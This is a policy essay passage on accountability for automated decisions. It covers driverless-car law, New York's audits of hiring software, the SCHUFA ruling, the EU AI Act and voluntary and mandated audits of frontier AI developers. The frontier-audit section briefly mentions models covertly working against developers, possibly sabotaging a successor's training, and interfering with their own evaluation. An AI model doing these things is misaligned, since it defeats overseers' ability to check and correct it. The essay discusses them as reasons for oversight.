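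The fines were tiny beside what General Motors had invested. Losing the permits hurt far more, and the DMV could take them away only because it found out that it had been misled. Under Britain's Act, individuals can also be prosecuted. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it must provide. A senior manager who consents to this also commits a crime, and the penalty can be five years in prison. The person the company has nominated to be responsible for the information is guilty too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk and someone then dies or is seriously hurt in an incident of that kind. In a case like Cruise's, the longer sentence would apply only if another person were later killed or seriously hurt, because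 the first victim was hurt before anyone misled the regulator.

Parliament thus stopped holding an individual responsible for the driving and made another responsible for the evidence given to the regulator. This seems the right place for a decider requirement, because someone in the company decides what to tell the regulator, while no one there steers the car around a particular cyclist. Parliament also allows a defence of due diligence, so nobody at a firm need fear prison because staff honestly misread a sensor log, though a manager may be tempted to pass off deliberate concealment as an honest mistake.

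### Who sets the acceptable risk

Drivers also do things that crash rates don't measure. They help a wheelchair user board, notice a passenger having a heart attack and move aside for a fire engine. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard about hesitant cars and awkward encounters with emergency services, and found no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. The cars on trial in London cannot take wheelchairs. A regulator could write a separate requirement for each of these tasks, but it would first have to identify them all.

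Even on safety alone, the Act leaves open the hardest question, which is how safe a vehicle must be. It counts a vehicle as safe if it travels to an "acceptably safe standard", but statistics cannot determine what is acceptable. A stricter standard may prevent some crashes by keeping mediocre software off the road, but cause others by leaving people at the wheel for longer. In the government's consultation, industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a standard higher than "careful and competent", while others thought "careful and competent" was too low for machines. Research by DG Cities, a British consultancy, suggested that a higher standard could greatly increase public support.

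The distribution of risk matters as well as the total. If automated vehicles cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but raised cyclists' deaths from 10 to 20, the city would be safer overall, but its cyclists would have good reason to object. The draft rules out any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group of road users but does not specify how large an increase would count as disproportionate. Added traffic can also offset a lower crash rate. Robotaxis that crash half as often per mile as other cars would still add to the number of crashes if their passengers had previously taken the bus.

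Companies should not settle these questions, because they profit from earlier approval while other road users bear part of the risk. Engineers and statisticians can estimate the effects of each option, but people whom voters can remove should choose between cyclists' safety and everyone else's. The Act gives Parliament part of this decision. Ministers draft the safety principles, and both Houses must approve the first version before any vehicle can receive authorisation. But the draft contains no number, so officials would decide how much risk it permits when they assess each vehicle. Utah's regulators have the same freedom in interpreting "consistent safety". Parliament could keep more of the decision by asking for a figure once there is enough British data, along with the crash rate at which a fleet must stop.

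London and the national government also disagree about who should grant permits. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency issues them, but a taxi-like service in London needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. TfL can refuse consent when a company applies, but cannot withdraw the permit afterwards. Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, defended this arrangement for the Department for Transport, arguing that safety standards should be the same across the country and that local authorities still have a say over local effects. The committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself, with powers to withdraw them and limit fleet sizes. There is a case for a third arrangement, with a single national safety standard, because a cyclist in Leeds deserves the same protection as one in London, and local control over how many cars may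 use the streets.

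## New York's hiring audits and the exemption for human decisions

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act frees the driver from blame and sets a safety standard in return. A New York City law on hiring software makes the opposite exchange. Employers must have the software tested for bias unless people make enough of the decision themselves.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to any "automated employment decision tool", software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to give applicants a score, classification or recommendation. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. Applicants who live in the city must receive ten business days' notice. They can request another form of assessment, but the employer may refuse. A first violation carries a penalty of up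 to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### When a person's judgment cancels the audit

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Those words could include almost any score that a recruiter reads. DCWP's rules narrowed them to three situations:

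- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer weighs the output against other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

The first draft, from September 2022, also covered employers who used the output to "modify" such a conclusion. DCWP dropped that wording three months later to make the definition more focused. Software that moves a candidate from eleventh to third place on a recruiter's list has modified the recruiter's conclusion, but an employer could argue that the software has not overruled it.

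Suppose a bank averages a recruiter's mark and a software score, each out of 100, with equal weight. The bank needs no audit because the software score does not outweigh the recruiter's mark. But the recruiter has 400 applications to read and gives nearly everyone between 70 and 75, while the software's scores run from 20 to 95. Among those applicants, the recruiter's marks can shift the average by at most 2.5 points and the software's scores by up to 37.5, so the software largely determines the ranking despite the equal weights.

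California's insurance law requires a physician to consider the patient's history before refusing treatment. New York's exemption doesn't require a recruiter to do anything comparable, spend a minimum time on each application, or be trained in when to distrust the score. An employer whose hiring policy gives the score no more weight than any other factor can therefore avoid the audit without meeting any requirement for the people who decide. The audit is still needed when a recruiter is involved, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who often rejected a biased system's advice still picked up its bias in favor of men.

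The exemption is narrower than some employers seem to believe, because the law counts screening as an employment decision. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants before anyone opens their files, the employer has relied on the software alone for those 900. The employer therefore needs an audit, even if people interview the remaining 100 and choose whom to hire. A tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply is exempt because those people have not yet applied.

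### What the impact ratio measures

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances and compares it with the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 60 of 200 women advance (30 percent) and 80 of 200 men advance (40 percent), the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

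American employment regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. One worked example in DCWP's rules is a tool that scores "culture fit". Only 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, against 75 percent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer who published that figure would have met the audit requirement. The example includes just 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap, but the law does not require anyone to check whether it does.

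The ratio also doesn't measure whether the employer chose the best candidates. A lottery among many applicants would produce ratios close to 1 but be useless for hiring. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 may predict job performance well, or it may reject the stronger applicants from one group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found that some used randomly generated applicant scores. The rules allow artificial test data when an employer has too little real data, but random scores provide no information about the tool.

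For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25, but no audit has to report that ratio.

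Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the ratios. In the example with 60 successful women out of 200, suppose the software also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 60 in 300, if none advanced, to 160 in 300, if all did, and the ratio from 0.5 to 1.33. By this method, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios reported. That is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that they resembled the other applicants, the share fell to 28 percent.

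### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in autumn 2023 as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Most of the employers were companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

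The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some had no openings in the city at the time, and others may use no such software or use it in an exempt way. Still others may have commissioned an audit but withheld it or posted it where nobody would look. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance," so researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not the violations. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Someone who applies to two companies with the same software may find an audit at only one, because the companies describe their hiring procedures differently.

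Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The researchers put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In a companion study, audit firms said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The threat from federal regulators has since declined, because the president ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. Employers still face private suits and remain subject to state and city law.

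Selective publication could explain why nearly all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. Both findings can be true because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit counts toward the 53 percent if even one of its ratios is low.

### Two complaints in two years

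DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that it had received two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). Such a low number is to be expected, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

In the December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office,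 which could have helped it judge the audits.

Even a perfect review of published audits would have missed employers who rely on the exemption, because it would cover only those who had already accepted that the law applies to them. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could matter more than better paperwork, because an inspector has to see how recruiters use a score to know whether the employer needed an audit.

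The department has become more assertive under Samuel Levine, its commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities. In October Levine set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Local Law 25 of 2026 orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill in the City Council would set up an office to take complaints about AI. Better inspectors can catch an employer who lies about the weight of a score, but none of these measures changes the three-part test, so the bank that openly gives the score half the weight would still need no audit.

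### SCHUFA and the "solely" automated decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a similar gap, since adding a token human reviewer can put a decision outside the article's scope. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. If that was right, the applicant had nobody to turn to, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had not made the decision.

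The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A bank employee's signature is therefore no longer enough to show that a person made the decision, and a court has to examine how far the score determines the outcome. It remains unclear how strong the influence must be. A lender that refuses 98 in 100 low-scoring applicants is surely covered, but one that refuses 60 could argue that it had other reasons.

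The ruling closes much of the loophole, but Article 22 still doesn't require anyone to measure whether the scores are accurate or biased. In New York, having a human decide exempts the employer from testing the software, while under the GDPR it exempts the organisation from having to offer human intervention later. The GDPR exemption is less strange, but it is no better for the applicant if the first human merely approved the score.

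### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". An exempt system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming documents into categories or improves the wording of a letter could qualify.

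The exemption for "preparing for an assessment" could have become as wide a loophole as New York's, since a supplier can describe any score as preparation for a recruiter's decision. But under the Act, a system on the high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job profiles them, so it counts as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

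The Act also has the supplier classify the system by its intended purpose, so two employers with the same product should not face different rules. A supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. Authorities can fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the Act's requirements. These provisions are untested because the high-risk rules for hiring do not apply until December 2027.

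### Auditing the tool whoever signs

Wright and colleagues recommend much the same approach for New York. They would require audits of any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They acknowledge a drawback, since the current exemption may encourage employers to rely less on software. That would be a good reason to keep the exemption if employers had to prove they had reduced their reliance, but they can currently qualify by rewriting a policy document.

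A city that wanted to keep some exemption could make it depend on the software's measured influence, as the SCHUFA ruling implies. Suppose software recommends 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the employer interviews 190 of those and 10 of the other 800. Recommended applicants have a 95 percent chance of an interview and the others about 1 percent, which casts doubt on any claim that the score is a minor factor. These figures don't disprove the claim, because good recruiters might have picked the same people without the software. The employer could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of applications, much as researchers hid risk scores from the judge in Wisconsin. Employers who claimed the exemption would file these figures with DCWP, so that an inspector could check their reason for not having an audit.

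Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a different approach in Illinois. Since January 2026, the state has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. The ban applies to discriminatory results, so employers cannot avoid it by giving the AI's score less weight. But Illinois does not require regular audits, so a rejected applicant would have to prove discrimination without the figures that New York's audits are meant to produce.

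Extending the audits to more employers would achieve little unless the audits also changed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the regulator in a standard format, for a public archive that companies could not quietly overwrite.

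An audit could also cover the whole hiring process instead of the software alone. If software passes 40 percent of both men and women, its ratio is 1. If recruiters then interview half of those men but only three-eighths of the women, 20 percent of male applicants and 15 percent of female applicants get an interview, a ratio of 0.75. Measuring who gets an interview would catch bias from both the software and the recruiters, and employers would gain nothing by adding a person who decides in name only. Wright and colleagues similarly propose that employers publish figures for their human reviewers too, since an applicant who avoids the software may face worse bias from a person. Small employers would need an exemption, because a shop that hires five people a year cannot produce a meaningful ratio.

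Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even if it is arbitrary. A lottery would usually pass, so a legislature that cared about the quality of hiring would have to add a test of whether the scores predict good work. Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, just as courts never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved. Employers can compare their hires' scores with their later performance, but this doesn't show how many good applicants the software rejected. To estimate that, an employer would have to hire a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants and measure their performance.

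## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

New York's hiring audits examine one tool for one kind of harm. *Frontier AI* developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are much harder to audit. The same model may write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions and help a chemist plan an experiment, so no law could realistically require a professional to sign each of its outputs. Legislators can instead make a person accountable for the company's earlier decisions to train a model, start using it internally and release it.

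A developer now makes those decisions itself, and an injured person can usually sue it for carelessness. Some bills would have relaxed that liability if an independent auditor had approved the developer's safety work. Others require the audit, and the developer's only benefit is any trust it gains from customers.

The audits would also certify different things. An Illinois bill has auditors check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, but the plan itself might be poor. Auditors can instead check whether the evidence in a company's risk report supports its conclusions, or whether a model is safe enough for its intended use. Only the model's safety comes close to an output requirement, and it is the hardest to check.

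### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments create a market for regulation. The government would decide what results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would turn the government's targets into technical requirements. Hadfield and Clark developed the plan further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

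Suppose a government allows driverless taxis one injury crash per million miles. One private regulator might test the software in simulation, while another puts monitoring equipment in the cars. A taxi company can hire the cheaper regulator, but a regulator loses its licence if the fleets it supervises exceed the crash limit. In theory, competition then lowers the cost of regulation without making it laxer.

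This depends on whether the government can measure the results. It can count crashes, but it cannot compare private regulators by the engineered pandemics their clients' models have caused if none have occurred. How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory analysis of such markets, warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies would adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators were looking, and regulators would have little reason to develop better methods. The paper recommends rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have caught, but the government would need capable inspectors of its own to find out what they missed.

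### What California offered certified developers

In 2025 California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed giving developers legal protection in exchange for certification. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified system would have a complete defence, unless they had acted with intent.

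The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticises shielding AI developers from liability in exchange for certification. In its example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate faults, because knowing about them might help a plaintiff prove intent. Certifiers would compete for clients, which could push them to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified.

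McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and the law that California finally enacted weakened it again:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect if someone sues over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took due care, until it accepts evidence to the contrary |
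| Enacted in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers little they did not already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed industry standards. A developer can now show a jury its audit, and the injured person can argue that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored it.

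The law also moved away from checking results. A June 2026 version included an "advanced safety standard" for systems that achieve "demonstrable outcomes". The enacted version defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and it does not require any developer to be audited.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to a California Senate press release. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". Until it does, no auditor can hold that title, and a developer that wants an audit must choose an auditor the state has not vetted.

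### Bills that require an audit

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several California bills that once included compulsory audits. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any audit requirement for AI. AB 1405, a companion bill to SB 813, would create a register of AI auditors, but it was still in a Senate committee.

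Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 with SB 315, which covers large-model developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law, including its own safety framework. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report any material deviations and sign the report. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

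In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to use one twice a year. The centre could discipline these organisations and refer a developer to the attorney general. A discussion draft precedes a formal bill, so it imposes no duties yet.

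### Four levels of assurance

Legislators who require an audit also need to decide how deep it should go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time and scope | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks on one system | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, and limited internal information about that system |
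| 2, moderate assurance | At least several months on one or more systems and the company's wider practices | Partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, unredacted safety documents and interviews with staff |
| 3 and 4, the higher levels | Progressively closer to continuous verification | Enough access, at the top, to detect deception by the company itself |

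The difference matters if, for example, a company says it stopped training a model after a worrying test. An auditor at the first level might read the memo ordering the stop. At the second, the auditor could compare the memo with the computing records and ask the engineers what happened. A company that had falsified its records and told its staff what to say might still pass either check. An auditor at the highest level would need evidence the company could not have fabricated, so this level would suit an agreement between rival governments.

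The first level may be enough for a customer choosing office software, but a legislature that wanted to release a developer from liability for catastrophic harm would need much more, because injured people would depend on the auditor having been right.

### METR at Anthropic

The most thorough audits so far are voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

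In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised closer scrutiny and announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

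Their first major report, published on 5 November, was on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help build their successors could leave people less time to notice danger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes work equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. This roughly resembles the second assurance level in duration and access.

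METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Different ways of analysing the main benchmark gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Better access had not removed the uncertainty, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. The company wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much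 better than undisclosed redaction, but the public must still trust METR instead of Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

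METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour and whether OpenAI would detect it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole but compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

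Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They can request more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce controls its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may also say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

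The most serious restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can test at least one of them but is not allowed to publish the results. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the gravest risks arise during internal use, long before a release, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. If Transluce found signs of this in an internal model, the full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would have to rely on that committee to act.

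Apollo is restricted in what it can report from conversations. If an engineer says in an interview that OpenAI ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### What outsiders gain

The public can learn things from even a restricted audit that it could not learn otherwise. A developer has good reasons to keep some safety information secret, since a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment might be dangerous to publish. An auditor can read that account and publish only a judgment. Without an auditor, the public has to rely on the company's word or on guesses by outsiders who have not seen the evidence.

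Auditors have already corrected a company's reasoning. METR (2026) found in the spring that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that informed outsiders disagreed on this point.

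Audits can also help the more careful companies. If two developers promise to test every model before using it internally and only one does, customers cannot tell which one kept its promise. The other saves money by skipping the tests. An audit that showed which developer did the testing would make keeping the promise worthwhile.

These benefits do not depend on giving the developer legal protection. They also do not depend on the auditor always being right, because the developer, its board and the courts can still reach another conclusion. If a certificate settled the matter, there would be no such check on the auditor's mistakes.

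### Harms too rare to count

An auditor would have too little data to certify outcomes. If a developer had released 50 models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on the catastrophe rate at about 6 percent of releases, which nobody would accept. Nor could the auditor safely wait for more data, because the first bad result could be the disaster that the audit was supposed to prevent.

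Auditors therefore have to judge indirect evidence, such as how a model behaves in tests, how well the company monitors it and whether staff respond to warnings, with few agreed standards for doing so. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called the current AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures or rules for auditors' professional conduct. These groups have an interest in delaying mandatory audits, but legislative staff agreed that the lack of a framework was the main obstacle. Illinois's bill requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, most of which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

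Models also change faster than auditors report on them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that rate continued, task length would grow more than threefold between the twice-yearly audits in the federal draft, tenfold between Illinois's yearly audits, and about 60 percent during an eleven-week assessment like METR's at Anthropic.

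Harder tests also take longer to build. Public models can now handle some of METR's newer tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, so producing the human comparison for one task of that length takes more than three working days. AI could do some of the grading, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. An auditor who used a model to grade another version of itself might therefore get too favorable a result, while human graders would take longer.

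AI systems under test have also interfered with their own evaluation, so an auditor has to check the test as well as the system.

### Who pays the auditor and who opens the door

New York employers choose the auditors of their hiring tools, and the enacted version of SB 813 lets developers do the same. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. But an auditor who delivers an unwelcome report may still lose next year's contract.

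METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have given METR only access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. METR says donations pay for the rest. Transluce likewise takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot.

An auditor that refuses payment can still lack independence in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and the organisation worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

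The last objection seems the strongest because a voluntary auditor can work inside the company only as long as the company allows it, whereas better rules could address friendships and donors could pay for more staff. Even an unpaid auditor who expects to need access next year has a reason to avoid a public quarrel over redactions. The right to disclose a refusal reduces this pressure, since a company that ends an embarrassing audit draws attention to itself.

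Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself without their providers' invitation, restrict the models' access to the EU market and fine the providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

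The Commission may know less about a model than an evaluator who has spent months inside the company. It could use the evaluator's findings if the law gave it the unredacted report, as Illinois's bill does for state officials. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would prevent a developer from punishing a critical auditor by hiring a different one. A public body could also assign the auditors, so developers could not pick a lenient one.

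### After the audit, someone has to decide

Suppose an auditor reports that a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause a disaster, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 5 percent. As with self-driving vehicles, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the model's benefits and what competitors are likely to do.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions about development. In METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, for example, METR could publish its view, but Anthropic applied the threshold and decided what followed. Giving METR a veto would change who decides, and the public would then need a way to hold METR accountable for releases it approved and for useful models it blocked.

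Anthropic now accepts a stronger role for government. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and that authorities should be able to block or reverse a release, as they can ground an unsafe aircraft. This would add an output requirement, with auditors providing the evidence, but leave the decision to an official who answers to an elected government.

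### Audits and signatures in financial reporting

American company law has required both since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Arthur Andersen audited both companies. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to Enron, so it risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts.

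Under the Act, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the certification was wilful. An outside auditor must also give an opinion on the annual accounts and, at larger companies, on the controls, but the executives must sign even if the company passes the audit.

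Executives who sign a company's accounts hear about problems that never reach the ledgers an auditor samples, such as a sales manager's plan to book next year's revenue early. But their bonuses may depend on the figures, so investors also want the opinion of an auditor whose pay doesn't. If investors relied on the audit alone, executives could hide a problem and blame the auditor for missing it.

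Congress also regulated the auditors. A committee of independent directors, not the executives, hires and pays them. They may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to another after five years. A public board inspects the audit firms and can discipline them. OpenAI's assessors also work under conflict-of-interest rules, but these come from an agreement with the company they assess.

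Even this system fails quite often. When the board's inspectors examined audits in 2023, they found that in 46 percent the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. Requiring executives to certify the accounts can fail too. Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion that its auditors had missed. A jury acquitted its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005, even though he had certified the accounts. Prosecutors must prove what an executive knew, which is difficult if subordinates take the blame.

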